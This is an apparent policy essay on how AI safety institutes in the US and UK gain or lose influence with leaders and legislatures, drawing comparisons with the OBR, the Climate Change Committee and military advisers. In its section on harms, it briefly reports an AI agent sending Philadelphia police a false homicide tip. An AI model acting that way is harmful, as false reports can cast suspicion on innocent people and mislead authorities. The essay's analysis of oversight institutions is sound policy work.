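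The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. In return for this independence, the OBR must assess only the government's actual policies and may not examine the effects of alternatives. This limit keeps it close to Pielke's science arbiter and makes it harder for ministers to accuse it of promoting its own program.

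In September 2022 the law did not stop Liz Truss's government from announcing large permanent tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had offered to prepare one, but the government did not ask it to. Investors sold British government bonds heavily, partly because there was no forecast and partly because they disliked the amount of borrowing, and the Bank of England intervened within days.

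Parliament closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before announcing measures above a set size, now 1% of national income, the government must ask the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for an assessment. If it does not, the OBR must notify the Treasury Committee and produce one anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. A similar law for AI could require an institute's assessment before a government approved or blocked the release of a powerful model. This would help prevent a repeat of Eat Out to Help Out, when a department made its decision before the scientific advisers knew about the scheme.

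The OBR also used its access to Parliament in November 2025. Before that month's budget, Chancellor Rachel Reeves had emphasized a downgrade in the OBR's productivity forecast. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, then wrote to the Treasury Committee that by October 31 the office had told the Treasury it was on course to meet its main budget target with about £4.2 billion to spare. The letter let members compare the private forecasts with what ministers had been saying. Hughes had legal protection against dismissal, but he resigned a few days later after the OBR accidentally made its budget report available online too early.

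Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the Climate Change Committee recommends carbon budgets, which limit the UK's emissions over successive five-year periods. Ministers propose the budgets and Parliament approves them. If ministers set a budget that differs from the committee's recommendation, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by June 30 each year, and the government normally has to respond by October 15.

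The government set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the CCC recommended, but it has found it harder to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. Ministers may find it easier to accept a distant limit than to make people replace their boilers this year, although they must respond to the committee on both.

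Unlike Congress, Parliament is constitutionally free to let officials report without a minister's approval. But it can also repeal any such protection with an ordinary law, which a government with a majority can usually get passed.

### The constitutional objection to bypassing the president

The US Constitution gives the executive power to the president, and the executive branch has long argued that this includes control over what subordinates tell Congress. On this view, a law that forbids superiors to review an official's report to Congress separates that official from the president, who is responsible for the official's work. The Constitution also requires the president to recommend to Congress such measures "as he shall judge necessary and expedient". If Congress orders a subordinate to recommend something else, it arguably takes over part of that judgment.

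The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has objected to several statutes that require officials to report directly to Congress. In 1982 it warned that the aviation administrator's duty to copy Congress raised serious constitutional problems. In 2008 it considered a law that required the Department of Homeland Security's privacy officer to report to Congress without prior comment or amendment by the department or the Office of Management and Budget. It concluded that officials could still review the draft, and that the ban on comment or amendment was not binding where it would interfere with the president's supervision of the officer.

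Congress cannot legislate or decide how to spend money without reliable information, much of which only the executive branch has. When the First Congress created the Treasury Department in 1789, it required the secretary to report to either house on matters it referred to him. That precedent is especially useful now because the Supreme Court relied heavily on the First Congress's practice in its latest ruling on the president's power over officials. It is not a perfect match, since the 1789 law did not forbid President Washington to read the reports before Congress did.

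Even if a law forbids clearance, the president can tell Congress that the report is wrong, propose a different policy and dismiss the report's author. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may forbid clearance, and it may never get a test case if the president ignores the law and nobody has a right to sue.

The objection is stronger against some laws than others. A duty to send Congress test results is easier to defend than a duty to recommend legislation, because reporting facts does not interfere with the president's power to propose measures. Likewise, a law that gives superiors a week to comment on a report is easier to defend than one that bars them from seeing it. A duty to share classified findings is harder to defend, since presidents claim wide authority over national security information. A law could partly address this by requiring that such findings go only to the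 intelligence committees, which already receive secret reports.

### Protected agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a 6–3 Supreme Court majority described executive officers as assistants to the president who must remain under presidential "superintendence". The Court did not rule on reporting duties, but that language will help a president who objects to them.

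The Court left a possible exception for offices that have no executive power. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case in which it had allowed the Federal Election Commission, then partly chosen by Congress, to do investigative and informative work of the kind that Congress could give to its own committees. Testing a model and reporting the result looks much like this work, at least while developers cooperate voluntarily. If Congress let an institute demand access to models or block their release, a court would be more likely to let the president dismiss the institute's director at will.

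By law, the president may remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board's recommendations bind nobody, which supports keeping that protection. However, the board can issue subpoenas and ask courts to enforce them, and it decides appeals by pilots and mariners against government penalties. *Trump v. Slaughter* lists deciding cases inside an agency among the executive powers that require presidential control, so the members' protection is now doubtful.

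Before the ruling, Trump had dismissed two of the board's members, vice chair Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking at work, harassing staff and missing meetings. He denied this and called the dismissal "a political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. Dismissals from independent agencies had been extremely unusual before 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). Neither removal is known to have been a response to a safety finding, but other members now know that the president may dismiss them too.

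On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also ruled in favor of a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct historical tradition. A new AI institute could not claim a comparable history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and says the Court found that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

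The ruling threatens the taxpayer advocate model less, because that model relies mainly on reporting rights rather than protection from dismissal. The advocate is also a department head's appointee, and the Court left the removal of such officials undecided. Even if the president may dismiss the advocate, the duty to report belongs to the office, so a successor would have to send the next report.

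Congress could also require a quorum for board decisions, as it already does for the NTSB. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way to limit a president's influence over an agency. But they can be dangerous for a body whose main job is to warn people, because a president could stop the board from adopting any findings by leaving enough seats empty. A law that let the remaining members or the senior staff send urgent test results to Congress would allow warnings to continue despite vacancies.

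## What influence AI safety institutes have without guaranteed standing

An AI safety institute without a seat or a protected channel has influence only when someone in power wants its findings. In 2026 the US center lost two directors, stopped publishing its evaluations and apparently had little part in the government's main decisions on AI models. UK AISI has no more legal protection than the US center, yet in November the prime minister quoted its conclusions to a parliamentary committee while calling for an international agreement on AI.

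### The US center in 2026

In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a feud with the administration, and Transformer cites hostility toward the company as part of the reason for his removal. Unnamed officials gave the same explanation in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Testing institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, so politicians may distrust a director because of the same experience that qualified them for the job.

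Chris Fall took over, and at about the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. This became public only in October, when CNA summarized a report by The Information that cited an unnamed senior Commerce official. If the account is right, the center had managers in the White House for much of the year while formally remaining in the Commerce Department.

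In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Bloomberg's *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* partly credits Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, for the agreements. By the end of May, the Commerce Department had removed the center's notice of the agreements from its website without explanation. Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal.

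President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI security, on June 2. It gave the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary "through the Director" of NIST.

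A draft from May named the NIST director as the person to consult. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed version added the commerce secretary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also notes that the phrase about working through the director was a late addition. The change meant that NIST's technical view would enter the process as the commerce secretary's, though this may have mattered little in practice, because a secretary can always instruct the director of an agency inside the department.

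The NSA director determines which models the framework covers. According to a letter from Republican senator Ted Budd (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Horizon points out that NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that followed within days, does not mention the Commerce Department.

By June 9, Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross in response and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The sources also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned the center's existing work to a new group.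 OpenAI publicly called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, which is awkward for the center because OpenAI is one of the companies it tests.

Later reporting supports the account of the halt. According to CBS News (2026), the government finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10. In November the Associated Press found that the center had still not resumed publishing its research. The pause therefore continued after one of the order's main tasks was finished, although officials could argue that they were still carrying out the rest.

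The center's own department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so the decision should have been among the easiest for the center to influence. Transformer instead describes a contest among people the president listened to: the former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as having given input when the White House first responded to Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

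The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the center had little effect. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The center tested the model days before it went offline, which could also mean that the result alarmed officials and helped prompt the controls. Outsiders cannot compare the center's findings with the decision because the center was no longer publishing them.

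Members of Congress then began asking questions. In his letter of June 26, Budd asked the administration to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help American researchers and developers, and cited the center's reports on security flaws in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and merely copied Lutnick, whose department runs the center. Congress asked again in August why the reports had stopped. The questions kept the matter in public view, but the center did not resume publication.

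Fall resigned as the center's director in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The center has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is its acting director.

On September 29 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for risk assessments and outside reviews of their models. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent in addition to its four named leaders. None of these six people comes from the center or the Commerce Department.

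The Force is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, religious organizations and others. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement did not explain what authority the Force would have. Nothing released at the time gave it a part in enforcing the accord. Checking whether the companies keep their promises would be natural work for the center, but the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Because the center is not part of the Force's leadership, it needs one of the members, or an official who can reach them, to present its findings. The Force may still consider those findings.

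### The route from a tester to the president

A tester's finding still has to pass through the center's director, the director of NIST and the commerce secretary before it reaches the president. Since Fall left, one person has held both director posts. That removes a step but leaves the center without a leader whose only job is to argue for its work. The secretary has no listed seat on the NSC under NSPM-1, so unless the secretary is invited, the finding has to reach the meeting another way.

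The White House has reportedly been creating a second route for the center to influence decisions. According to CNA, the October plan would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official, also unnamed, said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

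On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two former government officials, spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) is the same article, so it does not independently confirm the report. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. It is unclear whether the informal reporting is the October plan described differently or a separate step, and whether the three officials have moved.

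These reports have different sources and agree on the general direction, so the White House has probably increased its control of the center. They are much weaker evidence on the details. An instruction to report "informally" could mean a weekly phone call or a requirement to show Cairncross every finding first, and those would affect the center's independence very differently.

The new route may well be faster. Kratsios and Cairncross both advise the president, and the June order requires the agencies in charge of the framework to consult them. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected more broadly that the administration's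 treatment of model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and pushes aside risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

The reported arrangement gives the center additional superiors, one of whom had reportedly told it to stop publishing, so it is not an independent channel. Cairncross could get a test result to the president the same day if he wanted to. If he didn't, the center would have no more right to send it than before, and staff who went around him through Lutnick would be defying the people they now report to.

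### UK AISI and the prime minister

UK AISI is much larger than the US center, but its access to the prime minister has depended more on people and its place in government than on its size. In August 2025 the government appointed the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Number 10 and the institute and, as adviser, report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Test results could reach the prime minister through someone who knew how the institute had obtained them and what they left uncertain.

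Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. She can still advise, but she no longer works for the prime minister full time.

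By then the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Andy Burnham had become prime minister on July 20, 2026 and dissolved DSIT, the institute's parent ministry. Most of DSIT's work went to an enlarged business department. The institute is now in the same department as the prime minister's own staff, with no separate ministry between them.

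The institute now sits beside the AI Taskforce, whose main purpose is to spread AI through public services and promote growth. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, reports directly to the prime minister. The announcement gives the institute's director no direct reporting line to the prime minister. If the prime minister asks Vallance about a dangerous model, the advice will come from the chair of a body whose main job is to spread AI, although Vallance also has long experience of giving unwelcome scientific advice.

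Several of the people involved know the institute well. Ollie Ilott, who was appointed to run the Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026), had directed the institute's predecessor in 2023. Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). He can raise a test result with other ministers, but he also has to defend the government's plans for AI and economic growth.

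In late November the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. It told him that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable models. The Straits Times reports that Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to members of Parliament on November 30. He included the institute's statement that it remained "highly uncertain", though few ministers quote the uncertainty in the advice they receive.

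At the same hearing, Burnham announced his AI Cabinet Committee. The Prime Minister's Office listed no members other than Burnham and did not mention a place for the institute, so it is unclear whether the institute's staff will attend. Burnham can invite them, but a later prime minister can stop inviting them. If the staff were absent, Narayan would probably present the institute's findings.

### Allies in cyber security and access to models

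The institute has also had close ties to British intelligence from the start. In 2023 its predecessor's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organizations defend against cyberattacks, and has published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI.

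In April 2026 the institute found that Mythos had much greater offensive cyber abilities than any model it had tested before. Other parts of the government brought this finding to a wide audience within days. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (techUK, 2026) describes an open letter from the government warning business leaders about AI-assisted attacks, and a separate warning by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre in the Financial Times.

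Such alliances can bring an institute's findings into meetings that its own staff do not attend. The head of GCHQ takes part in Britain's National Security Council when the subject requires it, and could report the institute's results there. The US center has a similar relationship with the NSA, whose AI Security Center helps it with evaluations. But Horizon reports speculation that some of the US center's work is shifting to the NSA, which the June order made the more powerful of the two. A testing institute without rights of its own has little say in whether an intelligence agency supports it or replaces it.

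The June order may also have made it harder for UK AISI to see new models early. According to BGR, it provides for US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The arrangement is voluntary, but a company that follows it and treats UK AISI as a trusted partner would have to make the institute wait until the US government had finished.

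In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. It is unclear whether the American arrangement played any part in Anthropic's decision.

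The episode shows a limit of being close to a leader. The institute had just moved into the prime minister's office, and its technology chief was still his adviser, but neither obliged an American company to hand over a model. If the company refuses, the institute can tell the prime minister only what it has learned from older models and published research. Burnham has since used his position to help. In late November he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked what they were seeing in their own research, and called on AI companies to be transparent and accept independent evaluation by the institute.

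### What personal access achieves and how long it lasts

The November letter is the best evidence that an institute can influence a leader without formal standing. Burnham adopted the institute's warning as his own, asked the institute to publish it, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. That same week, an American testing body had no permanent director and could not publish an evaluation.

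However, a cyberattack that Burnham believed AI had assisted had also just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he had spoken to two leading AI executives that weekend. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes UnHerd writer Tom Ough, who thinks that both the attack and the letter were needed to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. It also cites the Financial Times, which described AI as a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office.

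If these commentators are right, Leung's ten weeks or so as Burnham's adviser did not make AI risk a priority for him. He promoted the AI minister and created the Taskforce in his first week, but mainly to pursue growth and better public services. The letter that held his attention arrived two months after Leung left the post, so her departure evidently did not cut the institute off. Its place in the Cabinet Office, the relationships among its officials and a frightening event may all have helped, but one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

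Personal access also leaves the leader in control of what the public learns. Burnham asked for the institute's letter to be published because he wanted people to read it, but he could have kept a more embarrassing letter private. Cairncross reportedly wanted the US center's reports to stop, and they stopped. In both countries, someone above the testers decided whether to publish.

Such access is often brief. Burns lasted four days and Fall about three months. Krishnan and Sacks, two of the White House's main AI advisers, both left their posts during the year, although Sacks stayed influential from outside. An institute that had won Krishnan's confidence in the spring would have needed another ally by the summer. Leung's double role lasted longer, a little over 13 months, and survived a change of prime minister, although no law would have prevented Burnham from ending it on his first day.

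An institute can also lose staff when it is moved closer to the leader. After Burnham dissolved DSIT, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Access to the leader is of little use if the people who can test a new model have left. A future prime minister who wants a smaller central office could also move the institute again, since only custom and convenience keep it there.

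Access to the prime minister also does not make an institute more available to the legislature. In July 2026, a House of Commons committee studying AI and the future of the workforce asked to meet the institute. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, the committee complained that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date during a recess, when members would be unavailable. The reorganization may explain the delay, but a legal duty to respond would normally have required a much faster answer.

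Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The adviser would prepare for AI's effects on jobs, especially those of new graduates, and advise on advanced AI models and the use of AI in public services. The job is broader than explaining test results, and nothing requires Burnham to choose someone from the institute.

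## Where a civilian testing body differs from the military

Access that depends on a leader's goodwill can end overnight, and the armed forces are the best-known case of advisers whom the law protects against that. An argument for giving AI safety institutes similar protection has three premises:

1. The armed forces have expert knowledge that leaders need for grave decisions.
2. Because they have this knowledge, the government gives them a right to be heard.
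3. An AI safety institute also has expert knowledge that leaders need for grave decisions, such as whether to let a developer release a dangerous model.

It follows that the government should give the institute a right to be heard as well.

Even if safety institutes were fully comparable to the military, that would not justify giving them a seat. American service chiefs may advise the president without a superior's consent, but no officer has a vote on the National Security Council (NSC), and the president decides whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs attends. Governments may also listen to soldiers partly for reasons other than their expertise, in which case an equally expert institute would have a weaker claim to be heard.

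### Why civilians give soldiers a voice

In his classic *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described officers as members of a profession whose expertise is the management of violence. He proposed a division of labor between officers and civilians that he called objective control. As Risa Brooks describes it in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), civilians decide when to use force and for what purpose, while officers advise them on military options, run the operations and stay out of politics. The Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* calls this a bargain in which officers receive autonomy in military affairs and in return serve whichever civilians legitimately hold power.

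Peter Feaver, another political scientist, doubted that professional ethics alone could keep an army obedient. *Agency Theory* summarizes his alternative, from *Armed Servants* (2003), which treats civilians as employers and the military as their employee. The military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it pursues its own goals, even if it pursues them energetically. Whether it works or shirks depends partly on whether officers expect civilians to notice and punish shirking.

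Advising civilians gives officers a particular opportunity to shirk, because civilians may be unable to judge the advice themselves. Officers who dislike a proposed mission can exaggerate its cost, and officers who want a larger budget can exaggerate a threat. Civilians protect themselves with audits and hearings, which Feaver calls "police patrols", and with "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who speak up if something looks wrong.

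Feaver's best-known principle is that civilians have "the right to be wrong", because voters chose them and can remove them. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, he and the historian Richard Kohn apply this principle to military advice. They argue that officers should tell the president what they think before he decides, even if it is unwelcome, and then carry out any legal order. The president is also entitled to see workable versions of the options he prefers, including ones his officers think are bad.

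Some of this reasoning applies unchanged to a testing institute. A minister is no better able to judge a test of a model's safeguards than the logistics of an invasion. Civilian leaders' right to be wrong applies too, so an institute could ask ministers to consider its advice but could not insist that they follow it. Experts can forget this limit. The Ashbrook Center (2007) criticized officers who believed that their advisory role entitled them to insist that civilians follow their advice.

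An AI testing institute may be tempted to exaggerate danger because doing so could bring it more money, or to understate danger because it needs a company's cooperation. Leaders would therefore need ways to check the institute's work, as they do with the armed forces.

Much of the writing on civilian control deals with how to keep people with weapons from taking over the government. This part of the theory does not apply to an AI safety institute, because its testers have no weapons. A government can cut the institute's budget or replace its director without risking a coup. A leader therefore has less to fear from giving an institute direct access than from giving generals the same access.

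Divided political control, however, could cause trouble for both the military and a testing institute. Huntington argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956) that the American Constitution now obstructs the civilian control it was designed to provide. Feaver and Kohn write that officers answer to both the president and Congress, and that politically skilled officers have learned to play one against the other. An institute with a protected channel to each could do the same.

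### Carrying out the decision

The armed forces must carry out the president's decisions, which gives them knowledge that other experts lack. To explain why officers should speak first, Feaver and Kohn give the example of a civilian adviser who proposes keeping an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast indefinitely to strengthen the president's negotiating position. Officers can tell the president how hard it would be to supply the ships and which later operations the navy would have to give up. Payne (2023) quotes Admiral Michael Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on the normal sequence: "you have the debate, the president makes the decision, and we march on."

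Unlike the military, a testing institute does not carry out the president's decisions. If he allows a release, the developer carries it out, and if he blocks one with export controls, other officials enforce them.

Officers also have bargaining power because the president needs the military's cooperation, so ignoring them is far riskier than ignoring a testing institute. In late 2006 President George W. Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq, against the advice of his key commanders there. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver 2011) concludes that full deference to those commanders would have ruled out the troop increase, but that disregarding officers' views altogether might have set off a "revolt of the generals" and destroyed political support for it.

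A government can also give the right to advise to people who do not carry out decisions. The director of national intelligence is a statutory adviser to the National Security Council, whose job there is to provide assessments. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is outside the chain of command, although he or she speaks for forces that will have to act.

An institute would also sometimes have work to do after a decision. If ministers allowed a release on condition that the developer first repaired the model's safeguards, someone would have to test the repair. Ministers who had not consulted the testers might promise a release date that left no time for the test.

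This difference explains why leaders listen to generals, but it does not show that they should be free to ignore testers. It may even strengthen the case for giving testers a legal right to be heard. A president planning a war will probably consult the military even if no statute requires it, but can easily leave out an institute that is not needed to carry out the decision.

### Rank, tenure and neutrality

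Leaders usually know what sort of person a senior officer is, because the officer has spent decades in one organization and the Senate has voted on each promotion. At the top ranks, the Senate votes on the officer by name for a particular post. The US center's leadership is much less settled. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

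Leaders can also become suspicious of AI specialists because of where they used to work, as happened with Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. Generals rarely face this problem because their previous job was normally in the same armed service.

The purpose of government testing is also in dispute, whereas few people question the purpose of an army, even if they disagree about which wars it should fight. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the mission of government evaluators is unclear if the largest AI companies are also encouraged to test their own models or hire outsiders.

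The most important difference may be in norms about resignation. Senior American officers almost never resign in protest, and Feaver and Kohn think this protects their access to the president. If presidents expected generals to resign publicly after losing an argument, they would choose more compliant generals and tell them less. AI researchers have no such norm. According to the Associated Press, President Trump made a series of changes to AI policy after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the technology's dangers. The resignation may not have caused the changes, but other researchers could reasonably conclude that resigning publicly works. A president might then hesitate to let AI researchers hear private deliberations.

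But the military falls well short of Huntington's ideal. Brooks cites surveys in which a significant number of military personnel did not think they should be apolitical. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* reports Feaver's finding that during the Cold War civilians habitually intruded into military matters and the officer corps became more politicized. Congress did not respond by taking away the chiefs' right to advise the president.

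Recent dismissals have weakened the contrast further. The reported reasons include disagreements with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and closeness to General Mark Milley, a former chairman whom Trump often criticizes, according to El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained*. Hegseth has also ordered the military to cut a fifth of its roughly 800 general and admiral posts by January 1, 2027, CBS News reports. Frankerl (2026) argues in *Uniformed Conformity* that Hegseth is replacing independent officers with ones who are close to him or willing to conform. If that is right, a general's advice may now be no more independent than an acting civilian director's.

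An established norm of neutrality makes advice easier to trust, but governments have not strictly required it before listening to the military. Congress could give an institute's director a fixed term and a clear purpose in a single law, but trust would take longer to build, and AI safety institutes have existed for about three years. After three decades of studying American officers and politicians, Feaver (2025) urges researchers in *Right or Wrong?* to concentrate on strengthening the norms that build trust between the two groups.

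### Access to information

An army knows how much ammunition it has and how many of its aircraft can fly, but an AI safety institute usually has to ask a company for the model it is supposed to evaluate. If the developer refuses, or supplies the model two days before release, the institute may have very little to tell the president, even if it has a right to speak to him.

Formal standing could make developers less willing to accept voluntary tests. A developer that suspects the US center's tests contributed to the June export controls on Anthropic's models has a reason to refuse the next one, and that reason becomes stronger as the center gains influence. The armed forces don't face this trade-off between influence and access to information, because they can assess their own forces without an outsider's permission.

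Military advisers also depend on others for knowledge of the enemy, and they are still expected to give advice when a foreign government hides its plans. Institutes can test open-weight models without permission. When they test a developer's model, it helps that they don't own the information, because the developer can rerun the test and dispute the result. Outsiders find it hard to check an army's account of its own readiness, so the army has a stronger temptation to misreport it.

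These replies do not remove the difficulty for the newest closed models, which are often the ones a leader most needs to know about. This difference is the most damaging because it affects whether the third premise is true. An institute without access lacks the expert knowledge its claim depends on. The objection is much weaker where the law lets officials compel access, as the EU's AI Office can.

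### Rival experts

The law names the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as the principal military adviser, but presidents have always had more than one source of military opinion. Feaver and Kohn point out that Abraham Lincoln's problem was deciding which generals to listen to. Bush had distinguished officers on both sides of the argument about troops for Iraq. Early in Trump's first term, his defense secretary, national security adviser and, later, chief of staff were all serving or recently retired generals. Feaver and Kohn consider it nearly certain that he trusted someone else's military opinion more than the chairman's.

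An AI safety institute competes with more sources of expertise than the military does, many of them outside government. A developer's own researchers usually know its model best. Universities study testing methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has technical staff and classified intelligence. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, although the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them.

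An institute therefore has to base its claim on its position rather than on knowing more than everyone else. It sells no model, no developer can dismiss it, and it can run the same test on several companies' products and compare the results. The third premise should be about disinterested expertise, which a leader cannot get from the developer.

Like a civilian institute, the NSA has no model to sell. It reaches the president through the defense secretary and the intelligence director, and the June 2026 order on AI security gives it a leading role. An institute that mostly repeated the NSA's work on hacking would have a weak case for advising the president separately. Its case is stronger on biological and chemical weapons, or on AI agents that fail in ways no attacker intended, because a signals-intelligence agency has less reason to specialize in them.

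Rival testers can also help the president by serving as what Feaver calls fire alarms. If a university team gets a very different result from the same model, the president has a reason to question the institute. Competition among the armed services has long served the same purpose.

### Harms that a security council does not consider

The Associated Press recently reported that an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Such a failure could be disastrous for someone the police wrongly suspected, but no president would convene the NSC over it. Much of the harm from AI is like this. It affects consumers, privacy or civil rights, and it often hurts many people slightly or a few people badly.

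A guaranteed seat on a security council could lead an institute to work less on these harms. Ministers would ask its director about cyberattacks and weapons, and the director would want to have useful answers. The US center has a small budget, so expanding its work on hacking would probably leave less money for studying how agents behave in ordinary use. Amos Toh's complaint about the administration's focus on national security suggests that these harms can be neglected even when an institute has no seat.

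The armed forces face less of this problem because most of their work is a security council's business. But the objection is about where a government should hear an institute. Congress could put a testing body's director on both the Domestic Policy Council and the NSC, as it did with the pandemic director. It could also leave consumer harms to the agencies that already deal with them. An institute that tests only for dangerous abilities would then lose little by focusing on security, though someone else would have to do the other testing.

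### Confidential advice and public tests

Military advice is private, and Feaver and Kohn summarize the rule as "speaking up, not speaking out". An officer should tell the president about a plan's faults before the decision but not take them to the press afterward.

The conduct of General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, illustrates the limits of this arrangement. *Balancing act* (Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky, 2026) draws on interviews with ten current and former officials in the weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In meetings at the Pentagon, Caine warned about the operation's scale and complexity and about possible American casualties. He was more reserved with Trump, and one source said that he was "definitely pulling punches". According to people familiar with his thinking, he wanted to keep his influence and avoid the kind of open clashes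 Milley had with the president.

A spokesman for the Joint Staff denied this and said that Caine confidentially gives leaders a full range of options, with the risks of each. Caine's supporters add that a chairman should not dictate policy. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the advice is secret. Caine has about the strongest legal right of any American official to advise a president, and it is still unclear how frankly he used it.

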